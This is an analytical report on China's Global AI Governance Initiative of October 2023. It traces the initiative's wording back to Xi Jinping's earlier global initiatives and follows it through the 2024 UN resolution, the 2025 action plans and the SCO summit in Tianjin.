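# China's Global AI Governance Initiative among Xi Jinping's Global Initiatives

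## The Belt and Road and the first three global initiatives, 2013 to March 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short Chinese government statement that makes eleven recommendations on how states should develop and govern artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. It followed a decade of broader foreign-policy proposals in much the same language. Those proposals are the best guide to who usually signs up to a Chinese "global initiative", what they sign up to, and whether any money or organization follows.

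### The shared future and the Belt and Road

Xi described humanity as a community with a shared future in a 2013 speech at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and Chinese officials have since presented every major initiative as a way of building that community. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, traces how Xi developed the idea with five points at the United Nations in 2015 and five goals in Geneva in 2017. The goals are lasting peace, common security, common prosperity, openness between cultures and a clean environment. Few people would object to these, but the office is more pointed about what it opposes: military blocs, unilateral sanctions, technological blockades, and "universal values" that, in its view, a handful of Western countries have defined for everyone else.

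The Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure, trade and investment abroad, is the oldest of the initiatives and the least like the others. Xi launched it in the autumn of 2013 with two speeches, one in Kazakhstan about overland routes and one in Indonesia about sea routes. Its main commitment was to build railways, ports, pipelines and power plants and to make trade along the routes easier. A government joins by signing a memorandum of understanding with Beijing, and more than 140 states have done so, according to *China's Global Security Initiative at Two* (Fravel, 2024). The memoranda are not binding, and the obligations are in separate contracts for particular projects.

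*China BRI Investment Report 2025* (Nedopil, 2026) puts the total value of Belt and Road construction contracts and investments since 2013 at US$1.399 trillion, across 150 countries by its count. About US$837 billion of this is construction, where a client abroad pays a Chinese firm to build something, and US$561 billion is investment, where the Chinese firm takes a stake. *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1* (Nedopil, 2026) found the busiest first half-year on record, with US$49.8 billion of investment and US$76.5 billion of construction contracts. Two lenders created for the programme, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Silk Road Fund, have helped to finance hundreds of projects.

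Funding construction with loans also damaged the Belt and Road's reputation. *China's Three Global Initiatives*, a digest of the annual reports to the US Congress by the advisory U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, quotes the development researcher Chen Yunnan on the programme's patchy environmental record and persistent accusations of "debt traps". The next initiative did not have this reputation, according to Chen, but it also did not include the Belt and Road's railway projects.

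### The Global Development Initiative, step by step

Xi proposed the Global Development Initiative (GDI) to the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2021. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the speech, he asked governments to put development high on the economic agenda and to speed up work on the UN's 2030 Agenda, the goals on poverty, health, education and the environment that all member states adopted in 2015. The GDI is the clearest example of how a Chinese initiative grows, because it went through nearly every stage.

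A written text followed within a day. In *Letter dated 22 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2021) sent the UN Secretary-General a concept paper and asked him to circulate it as an official document. The paper is about three pages long and lists eight principles, including "people-centered" and "innovation-driven", followed by eight priority areas: poverty, food, vaccines, development finance, climate, industrialization, the digital economy, and transport and trade links. *China's global initiatives* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), criticizes the paper for offering no concrete steps beyond better communication and coordination. That is nearly right, but the paper does include one organizational idea, a "Group of Friends", which is an informal group of states, usually at the UN, that backs a proposal without taking on treaty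 obligations.

The group's membership gave China a countable measure of support. Within a year of the speech, more than 55 countries had joined, by the Commission's figures. In *Rising to Challenges and Building a Bright Future Through Cooperation*, Xi (2022) had already claimed a larger number in April 2022, the support of nearly 100 countries. The two figures measure different levels of commitment, since "support" can mean one friendly sentence in a communiqué, while members of the group have at least joined a list. Among Arab states, 17 endorsed the GDI and 12 joined the group.

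China announced funding for the initiative in June 2022, when it hosted a High-level Dialogue on Global Development and presented 32 measures. The largest was a Global Development and South-South Cooperation Fund of US$4 billion ("South-South" means between developing countries). China also opened a Global Development Promotion Center and began a list of projects, mostly small ones in fields such as food security and poverty reduction, which its aid agency runs with UN bodies. By September 2023 the State Council Information Office had reported more than 200 projects with good results, over 100 supporting countries and organizations, and over 70 Friends. Fravel found 80 Friends holding regular meetings in 2024. The initiative was still getting high-level attention four years after its launch, when China's premier spoke at a meeting devoted to it in New York in September 2025 (Li 2025, *Address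 by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting*).

An initiative usually starts with a speech, followed by a short text, a concept paper, a Group of Friends, mentions in joint statements and, in some cases, a fund or a centre. Most of these steps cost little. The US$4 billion fund equals about 0.3 percent of the Belt and Road's cumulative total, though this is only a rough guide to scale because the fund is aid money and the Belt and Road figure counts commercial deals. In return, China gets a standing presence at the UN. The Commission argues that working through UN agencies, rather than country by country as the Belt and Road had done, lowers China's costs and lends its aims legitimacy.

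### Security, then civilization

Xi announced the Global Security Initiative (GSI) on 21 April 2022, in an online speech to the Boao Forum, an annual conference that China created to promote Asian economic integration. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier. Xi asked states to commit themselves to six things:

- security that is shared, and that covers economic and social threats as well as military ones
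- respect for sovereignty, with no interference in other countries' affairs
- the UN Charter, and no "Cold War mentality" or rival blocs
- serious attention to every country's "legitimate security concerns"
- dialogue in place of war and unilateral sanctions
- joint work on newer dangers such as terrorism, climate change and cyberattacks

Little of this was new. Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, traces most of it to Chinese doctrine of the 1990s and some to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence of 1954. He also sees a contradiction in the principle of respecting legitimate security concerns, because each state decides for itself which of its concerns are legitimate, and acting on them often threatens a neighbour. Two countries that claim the same land can both appeal to the principle. Fravel suspects that China uses it selectively, to favour its own interests or its partners'.

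The GSI moved more slowly than the GDI. Ten months passed before China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which listed twenty areas for cooperation and the forums in which to pursue them. The ministry announced no new fund but pointed to an existing China-UN trust fund for peace and development. It promised high-level conferences "in due course"; Fravel found that none had taken place by May 2024. The GSI also had no Group of Friends and no memorandum to sign. The only measure of support was China's own count of governments that had expressed appreciation. The foreign minister, Qin Gang, put the count at over 80 countries and regional organizations when the ministry released the paper in February 2023, and a year later officials put it at over 100.

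On 15 March 2023 Xi added the Global Civilization Initiative (GCI) at a meeting hosted by the Chinese Communist Party and attended by more than 500 political party leaders from over 150 countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Xi Jinping Attends the CPC in Dialogue with World Political Parties* (2023) that Xi asked countries to respect the diversity of civilizations, uphold common human values, make use of their own history and culture, and expand exchanges between peoples. The request on common values is the most politically significant. Xi named democracy and freedom among these values but also asked countries to "refrain from imposing their own values or models on others", which leaves each country to define democracy for itself.

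The GCI had the least concrete activity of the three initiatives. The State Council Information Office's account of how China carries it out lists party summits, culture festivals and some 3,000 pairs of sister cities or provinces, many of which predate the initiative. Support for the GCI is also hard to separate from support for the other two, because joint statements signed after March 2023 usually endorse all three together. Chinese officials now group a fourth initiative with these, the Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, which the foreign ministry says covers the reform of international institutions.

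### A new order, or a list of slogans?

The Commission argues that the three initiatives together form a blueprint for a system of global governance that would replace the order led by the United States and its allies. Under that system, China would take a leading role, and human rights and democracy would no longer serve as a standard for how states behave. The Commission cites as evidence the initiatives' prominence in China's 2023 law on foreign relations and the wording of the speeches. It concedes that the details remain "amorphous".

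China's own account, in the State Council Information Office's September 2023 white paper, is that the shared future means reforming the international system, not dismantling it. The office says there is one system, with the UN at its core, and that China will never seek hegemony. The two accounts are closer on values, since the office openly rejects a universally applicable model of democracy. They disagree about whether equality under the UN Charter or Chinese primacy would follow once American alliances and Western standards had lost their influence. Both sides quote much the same passages, so the texts alone can't settle the question.

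Other governments' responses are more informative, and Fravel has the best evidence on them. He checked whether forty countries, all members of regional organizations that China had targeted for the GSI, had formally supported it in joint documents with China. Seventeen had, usually in a phrase or two. Indonesia would only "take note" of the GSI, and the Philippines only agreed to explore cooperation, though both had joined the GDI's Group of Friends. Nepal declined outright, citing its non-alignment. China's records of meetings with Azerbaijan and Kuwait report support for the GSI, but those countries' own records don't mention it. These findings make the official figure of over 100 supporters, for which China has published no full list, hard to take at face value.

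Implementation was also uneven. The summit declarations of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian grouping that includes China, Russia and India, omitted the GSI in both 2022 and 2023, perhaps because India would not endorse it. The five Central Asian states said in May 2023 that they were willing to carry out all three initiatives. China's favourite success story was the restoration of ties between Saudi Arabia and Iran in March 2023. Wang Yi, who was foreign minister when the GSI was launched, credited the initiative for it. Fravel gives China less credit, because Iraq had mediated from 2021 until the summer of 2022 and China came in near the end.

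Fravel thinks the GSI's vagueness is deliberate and does not conclude that the initiative is empty. A broad text offers every government something to like and sets no target that China could miss. The GSI is specific only in its opposition to American alliances, and he sees a long effort to build support where US influence is weaker. His reading fits the Commission's view of China's aims reasonably well, but it fits much less well with the idea that a new order is taking shape. The Commission's own finding from the Middle East is also evidence against that idea, since the initiatives appear in joint communiqués across the region but many local governments are not aware of them. However, the GSI was only two years old when Fravel wrote, and his count does not cover the GDI, which did better.

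### Technology before the AI initiative

China had already tried an initiative on a single technology. On 8 September 2020 Wang Yi proposed a set of rules for data, recorded in the foreign ministry's *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020). Many observers took it as a reply to the Clean Network, a Trump administration programme to keep Chinese companies out of internet infrastructure. DigiChina's *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, sets out the initiative's eight tenets. Under these, states should not use technology to damage other countries' critical infrastructure, steal important data or conduct mass surveillance abroad. They should not directly access data held in another country, and police who need such data should request it through legal channels. Companies should obey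 local law and build no backdoors into their products. The first tenet, on keeping supply chains open, most directly served Chinese firms under American pressure.

Xi tailored the proposal to each audience. In November 2020 he stressed security and stability to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, added the digital economy a week later for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, and spoke to the G20 about digital growth and global rules. Russia, Pakistan, Tanzania and others responded warmly, and in March 2021 the Arab League became the first regional organization to agree on its own version with China. DigiChina found that China's promotion of the proposal then slowed markedly. China later agreed on a second regional version with Central Asia, and its foreign ministry included both regional versions in the GSI concept paper under "information security".

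The initiatives first treated AI as a field for development cooperation and later as a security matter. In the 2021 GDI paper, Zhang mentioned AI once, alongside big data and 5G, as a field for cooperation that could help poorer countries catch up. Xi's GSI speech did not mention it. On the foreign ministry's list of February 2023, item 15 of 20 was about preventing and managing "potential security risks" from AI and other emerging technologies. The ministry referred to China's existing position papers on AI's military uses and ethics, and offered to promote "an international mechanism with broad participation" that would develop standards and norms by consensus.

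The State Council Information Office brought the two strands together in a white paper on 26 September 2023, three weeks before Xi announced the AI initiative. It said the world lacked sound governance of AI, and called for rules that would support innovation while guarding "the red line of human security" and balance the interests of all countries, "especially developing ones".

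## The AI initiative of October 2023 and what it took from the earlier ones

### Between chip controls and a British summit

Xi gave the AI initiative two sentences in *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum on 18 October. They came in the fifth of eight steps for improving the Belt and Road, shortly after he promised to raise the number of joint laboratories with other countries to 100. Under an earlier step, he announced 700 billion yuan of new financing from two state banks and another 80 billion for the Silk Road Fund, but he announced no money for the AI initiative.

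China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which is under two pages long, within two days of the announcement, far sooner than the GSI's concept paper had appeared. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate the initiative to the General Assembly under five agenda items, including technology for sustainable development, information security, cybercrime and the treaty banning biological weapons. Two years earlier he had put the GDI under development and partnership items only.

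The choice of venue matters because most Belt and Road countries are developing countries. In *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, a December 2023 briefing from the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, Eto argues that Beijing chose the forum to present AI governance from the standpoint of countries that are weak in the technology. China has some of the world's most advanced AI, but it sees an advantage in keeping the position of a developing country and setting itself apart from the industrialized ones. Eto thinks Beijing sees writing AI rules as a competition in which the support of developing countries counts. Many of the governments at the forum were also potential customers for Chinese AI, and they had reason to welcome a promise that suppliers would obey local law.

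The United States tightened its controls on AI chips one day before the speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains the changes. Since October 2022, exporters had needed a licence to sell chips above a certain performance level to China. The new rules added a limit on "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, to stop manufacturers from designing around the old threshold. They also covered any company headquartered in China, even if it bought through a foreign subsidiary. The bureau put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its trade blacklist. International Business Times named Nvidia's A800 and H800 among the chips affected.

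The initiative probably wasn't a reply to that particular announcement, despite the timing. Governments rarely draft and clear a text like this overnight, and China had already used the phrase "exclusive groups" about AI in November 2022. But that was about six weeks after the first chip controls, so it is quite plausible that the initiative was a slower reaction to American policy as a whole.

Two weeks after the launch, China used language close to the October text at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Britain had invited China over the objections of the former prime minister Liz Truss. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes Wu on a "people-centred approach" and on developing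 "AI for good", and Reuters quotes him on the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI.

In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) reports that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security took the line on equal rights as a reference to the chip controls. Drexel saw little prospect of cooperation between two countries close to an economic war. Robert Trager of Oxford was more hopeful, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons although they did not have good relations.

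### The eleven recommendations

In the three-paragraph preamble, China describes AI as a source of huge opportunities and "unpredictable risks", asks for equal emphasis on development and security, and calls on countries to agree on frameworks, norms and standards. The initiative, which has no signatories, also invites companies, research institutes and individuals to take part.

Four of the eleven recommendations that follow are mainly diplomatic. One calls on those who provide AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs. The Chinese version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), adds that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. It also directs the complaint about manipulation at those who exploit a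 technological advantage in AI, which is a clearer reference to the leading powers.

The recommendation on equal rights is the most obviously about the United States. China says that all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. It wants AI knowledge shared and the technology made open source. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. In the Chinese version, it calls both the obstruction and the disruption "malicious". The word makes the accusation harsher but also narrows the principle, because a government that restricts exports for its own security can always deny malice.

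The other two diplomatic recommendations are about who decides. China wants decisions made gradually and by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It also wants a stronger voice and more assistance for developing countries. It supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, without specifying its membership, powers or budget. The institution China eventually backed was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states founded in July 2026.

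Five recommendations are specific to AI and would look ordinary in a European or American policy paper:

- test and assess AI systems according to their level of risk, make them more explainable and predictable, and keep them under human control
- pass laws that protect privacy and data
- avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, from data collection through to the finished product
- set up ethical guidelines, ethics review and clear lines of responsibility
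- develop technology that helps to govern AI, including AI that guards against AI risks

The remaining two, on the people-centered approach and on "AI for good", are mixtures. The people-centered one includes support for work on climate change and biodiversity. The one on "AI for good" covers international law, terrorism and organized crime, and includes a request that major countries in particular be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

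The technical points slightly outnumber the diplomatic ones, but China's foreign ministry chose mostly diplomatic points for its own summary. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of the speech, includes equal treatment, opposition to exclusive groups, consensus, the UN institution and aid to developing countries among the "core components". Risk-based testing is the only technical item. The list omits privacy, discrimination and ethics review, though it also omits sovereignty, which is a diplomatic point.

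Eto calls the document short and lacking in depth, which is hard to dispute. The recommendation on testing, for example, does not specify who would run the tests, what counts as high risk or what should happen to a system that fails.

### Tracing the phrases

Much of the diplomatic language was familiar. The table compares six phrases with earlier texts, including two speeches by Xi. *Bolstering Confidence and Jointly Overcoming Difficulties To Build a Better World* (2021) proposed the GDI, and *Join Hands on the Path Towards Modernization* (2023) proposed the GCI. For the Belt and Road, the table uses a government white paper of 10 October 2023, reproduced in China Daily's *The Belt and Road Initiative* (2023).

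| Phrase in the AI initiative | Apparent source | What the earlier texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" | GSI | The same words are in the first principle of the GSI concept paper, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the idea to 2014. |
| "people-centered approach" | GDI | Xi used the same English words in 2021, but a different Chinese term. |
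| "humanity's common values" | GCI | Xi named the same six values in March 2023. He had already named them in the 2021 speech. |
| "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" | Belt and Road | The white paper in China Daily makes these the programme's founding principles. The GDI and GSI papers use them too. |
| "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" | GSI and GCI | The GSI paper asks for equality in "rights, rules and opportunities"; Xi asked for "fair rules". |
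| "representation and voice of developing countries" | GDI | The concept paper that Zhang sent to the UN has nearly the same phrase. |

The phrase "people-centered" links the AI initiative to the GDI less closely than the English suggests. Xi's term in 2021 was *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, which puts "the people" as a political body at the centre, whereas the AI initiative uses *yi ren wei ben*, which takes human beings as the foundation. A closer source is the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which pairs a "people-centered approach" with "the principle of AI for good". China submitted it to a meeting on the treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons, according to Wang's *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (2022).

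Most of the technical content also came from the position paper. It covers tiered management, human control, ethics review and the protection of personal information, often in almost the same words as the AI initiative. The first three global initiatives contain nothing comparable. The drafters could also draw on other Chinese AI documents. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes fairness, privacy and controllability among six basic requirements for AI. For military AI, the drafters could use the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 2020 data security initiative had already addressed some of the issues around personal data.

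The initiative's points on open-source release and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion seem to be new. Neither topic appears in the 2022 paper's recommendations or in the founding texts of the earlier global initiatives.

The wording that the AI initiative shares with the earlier ones shows that its drafters used the standard vocabulary of Chinese diplomacy. It doesn't show that they took a given phrase from a given initiative, since all four of the phrases most often linked to the series also appear, with small variations, in the Belt and Road white paper that China published eight days before the launch. The overlap with the 2022 ethics paper is much better evidence of copying, because two drafters are unlikely to independently come up with a phrase as odd as "responsibilities and power boundaries".

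Stock phrases are even weaker evidence of intent, because officials would have used them whether they sincerely wanted to share the benefits of AI or wanted Chinese dominance. The drafters' changes to the usual wording are more informative. In February 2023 the foreign ministry had offered to promote an international "mechanism" on AI security. By October this had become an "institution", with a possible place in the UN framework. The drafters also extended the 2022 complaint about exclusive groups to cover monopolies, coercive measures and the AI supply chain. These changes suggest two fairly concrete aims, a formal international body and an end to the chip controls.

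### Below the three, above the rest

On launch day, the foreign ministry called the AI initiative part of China's effort to advance the community with a shared future and the GDI, GSI and GCI. This wording makes it a means of carrying out those three initiatives, and official lists have not grouped it with them. The concept paper for the Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, in the copy hosted by NUDT, a Chinese military university, places the new initiative directly after the GDI, GSI and GCI, although the AI initiative was nearly two years old by then.

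Eto ranks the AI initiative somewhat higher. Xi announced it in person at an international conference, as he had the GDI, GSI and GCI but not the data security initiative. In Eto's reading, those three are bids for influence over the economy, military affairs and values, and the AI initiative adds science and technology as a fourth domain. It also helps China look like an earnest supporter of international development.

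A more modest reading, closer to the ministry's own description, is that the AI initiative applies the series to a single technology. Kong (2025) supports this reading in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a brief from the East Asian Institute in Singapore. Kong describes "people-centred, with AI for good" as the principle behind China's approach and finds it in line with all three initiatives. Kong also notes that China uses its own platforms, such as the Belt and Road, to build agreement on AI while taking part in the global summits. At the Paris summit in 2025, according to Kong, the United States put the freedom to develop AI first, the European Union concentrated on regulation, and China stressed equitable rights to development.

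The AI initiative only partly matches the earlier ones, however. The ministry divided its proposals into development, security and governance. The first two correspond to the GDI and the GSI, but there is no heading for civilization, and the GCI's contribution is limited to the list of common values and some respect for national differences. The single-technology reading still explains the AI initiative's rank better than Eto's does, since a fourth domain equal to the others would presumably have been listed with them. China has not neglected the initiative despite its lower rank. In November 2025 it submitted the text again, as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), to a UN panel on science and technology.

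### Whose rights?

In the text, "people-centered" means that the goal is the wellbeing of humanity, on condition that AI development ensures "social security" and respects "the rights and interests of humanity". "Social security" here translates a Chinese term for the safety of society, not pensions. "AI for good" is mostly about purposes: AI should serve the common values and comply with international law, terrorists and criminals should not be able to misuse it, and armed forces should handle it with care. Neither phrase refers to individuals' claims against companies or governments.

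Critics could object that the humane language is a cover for the rights of states. *Unpacking China's Multilateral Initiatives* (2023), from Georgetown University's Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues, describes the three earlier initiatives as in some ways a repackaging of state sovereignty and noninterference. Much in the AI text supports this view. The equal rights to develop and use AI belong to countries, and the words "human rights" never appear, though Xi had spoken in the GDI speech of protecting and promoting human rights through development, under the heading of a people-centered approach.

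But the initiative does cover the treatment of individuals. The strongest example is its recommendation against discrimination, because it applies to every stage from data collection to the use of a product and makes no exception for governments. A state that used biased facial recognition against an ethnic minority would go against it. China also asks for respect for the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups", though this is vaguer.

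The privacy recommendation opposes only the "*illegal* collection and use of personal information", and each country's own law determines what is illegal. A government that authorizes its own surveillance can therefore comply without changing anything. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall quotes, sees some tension between China's use of computer vision for surveillance at home and the values it endorses in international agreements.

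The objection is therefore right about priorities, but it would go too far to dismiss the protections for individuals as meaningless. Their main weakness is that nobody outside a country could enforce them, because China asks for respect for national differences in policy. For example, China's July 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", a phrase that Eto thinks could serve as a basis for controlling public opinion. Eto expects Beijing to keep such rules and to reject outside criticism of them as interference in its internal affairs.

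## From the United Nations to the Tianjin summit, 2024 to September 2025

### The General Assembly resolution

China could circulate the AI initiative at the UN without other countries' agreement, but in 2024 it sought that agreement through a General Assembly resolution on AI "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. The United States had already led the UN's first resolution on AI in March 2024, with China among the 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

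China's draft resolution of 25 June, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), had 28 sponsors, half of them African states and none of them Western. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* gives the final number of co-sponsors as 143, including the United States. The wording did not change before adoption, so any bargaining with Washington was probably over before China tabled the draft.

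The text shows signs of such bargaining throughout. In the AI initiative, China had claimed equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) calls for states to have "equal opportunities" while respecting intellectual property. It also calls for governments to weigh the risks of open-source AI as well as its benefits, and to transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse. The resolution refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase missing from the AI initiative. It excludes military AI and doesn't mention sovereignty, privacy or the manipulation of public opinion.

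China's complaint about chip controls remained as a request for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". ABC News reported that Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told reporters American restrictions did not foster such an environment. He was objecting to a new US Treasury proposal to limit American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The United States had supported the same clause, presumably because it does not call export or investment controls discriminatory.

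The resolution is not binding, and most of its paragraphs only "encourage" or "call upon" states and organizations to act. Its one specific task was for the UN Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties that developing countries face in AI. China gained a UN text on AI that it had written and nobody had opposed. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the resolution as embodying the core principles of both the AI initiative and the GDI. The link to the GDI is more convincing, because the resolution is overwhelmingly about development.

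### Ten actions and a Group of Friends

The foreign minister, Wang Yi, returned to the UN in September 2024 with a plan for carrying out the resolution. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) lists five goals, covering infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety, and ten actions for China. In eight of the ten, China says only that it is "ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories or develop language resources. In another, it promises training programmes but gives no number or date. China made only one verifiable commitment, to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The ministry gave no budget for the plan, although China had set up a fund for the GDI.

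The plan brought back privacy and risk assessment, which the resolution had omitted, and included "sovereign equality" among its principles. It left out the complaints about exclusive groups and monopolies, which Wang made himself when he presented it. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, warned against building walls and against using AI as "a tool for maintaining hegemony", and called for a governance mechanism within the UN framework that would include every country. China could therefore offer poorer governments a plan for cooperation without asking them to take its side in its dispute with Washington.

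Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a format China had already used for the GDI. China and Zambia co-chaired its first meeting on 3 December 2024. China Daily reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France. Attendance is weak evidence of support, since American diplomats may just have wanted to know what China was doing. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes the meeting's purpose as helping states use the group and carry out the capacity-building plans, with no obligations attached.

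The group seems to have mainly held events. Over 70 countries sent representatives to one in New York in May 2025, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025).

### Two action plans in one week

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its thirteen points are much more detailed than the AI initiative's eleven recommendations. They call for:

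1. joint efforts to seize AI's opportunities
2. innovation and fewer technology barriers
3. wider use of AI in industry, health care and farming
4. data centres, clean power and a common standard for computing power
5. open-source communities across borders
6. high-quality data and lawful data flows
7. standards for AI's use of energy and water
8. technical standards, with a role for existing international standards bodies
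9. use of AI in public services
10. risk testing, emergency response and traceable AI services
11. implementation of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024
12. aid for developing countries' AI capacity
13. dialogue among companies, researchers and governments

The plan has no deadlines or funding, and most points begin with some version of "we need to". Only the tenth point is mainly about safety. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, interprets the plan and the accompanying proposal for a new organization as part of a shift from exporting infrastructure to reshaping global norms. That seems only partly right for the plan, which is mostly about building and using AI. Its norms are mostly milder versions of those in the AI initiative.

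| Topic in the AI initiative | UN resolution, July 2024 | Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based testing | No testing system | Joint risk assessment; shared testing methods | Tiered management and a testing system |
| Privacy | No mention | Kept | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Sovereignty | No mention | "Sovereign equality" | "Respecting national sovereignty" |
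| Exclusive groups and supply chains | A non-discriminatory business environment | No complaint; cooperation on supply chains | Fewer "technology barriers" |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Military AI | Expressly excluded | No mention | No mention |
| International institution | UN coordination of development aid | A governance system under the UN | Two new UN mechanisms |

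The two UN mechanisms are a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ministry called the UN the "main channel" for helping developing countries close the digital divide.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is not in the thirteen points. TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) reported that WAICO would tentatively be based in Shanghai and would respond to the needs of the Global South. Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025) reported Li's warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reported that WAICO was meant to complement the UN's work and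 share China's advances in AI. WAICO would promote cooperation, whereas the institution China suggested in 2023 was to "govern" AI.

Three days earlier, the Trump White House had published *America's AI Action Plan*, in which it set out to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, export them to allies, and "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argues that the administration was more annoyed by those bodies' "burdensome regulations" than by Chinese influence. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the plan's attention to governance bodies but finds that it treats partner countries mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

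China's plan was worded more politely toward other countries, but it also had a commercial side, including "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry". Both governments wanted other countries to build on their technology, but the United States openly wanted to keep its lead, while China described AI as an "international public good".

### The fourth global initiative

Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative (GGI) in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, at an enlarged summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO). Xinhua's *Xi proposes Global Governance Initiative at largest-ever SCO summit* (2025) reports that leaders from more than 20 countries attended. Xi told them that nobody should impose "the house rules of a few countries" on others. The Chinese government's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* explains his five principles:

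- **Sovereign equality.** Every country takes part in decisions as an equal and chooses its own social system.
- **International rule of law.** There are no double standards, and rules for emerging areas need "extensive consensus".
- **Multilateralism.** The UN is the core platform, and countries avoid "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements".
- **A people-centered approach.** Governance should improve people's wellbeing and sense of safety.
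- **Real results.** Developed countries provide more resources, and developing countries do what they can.

The government also gives each of the four global initiatives a task: the GDI is to promote cooperation on development, the GSI is to promote dialogue over disputes, the GCI is to promote exchange between civilizations, and the GGI is to set the direction for reforming international institutions. The government says that the Global South has too little representation in these institutions, that states ignore the UN Charter and Security Council resolutions, and that the institutions get too little done.

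AI comes up under the third fault, alongside cyberspace and outer space, as a new frontier with "governance gaps". It is also among the priorities for reform, with finance, climate change, trade and the same two frontiers. The government doesn't explain what the gaps in AI are, and it mentions neither the AI initiative nor WAICO. The GGI made China's existing demands on AI part of a general case for changing how the world makes rules. For example, China's opposition to exclusive groups and insistence on consensus now applied to every field.

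### Nine signatures out of ten

SCO leaders issued a separate statement on AI in Tianjin on the same day, without India. The English translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* and the SCO's official Russian text both list nine states: Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. All ten SCO members signed the summit's main Tianjin Declaration, according to DW. The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025) reported that India accepted that declaration's own passages on AI.

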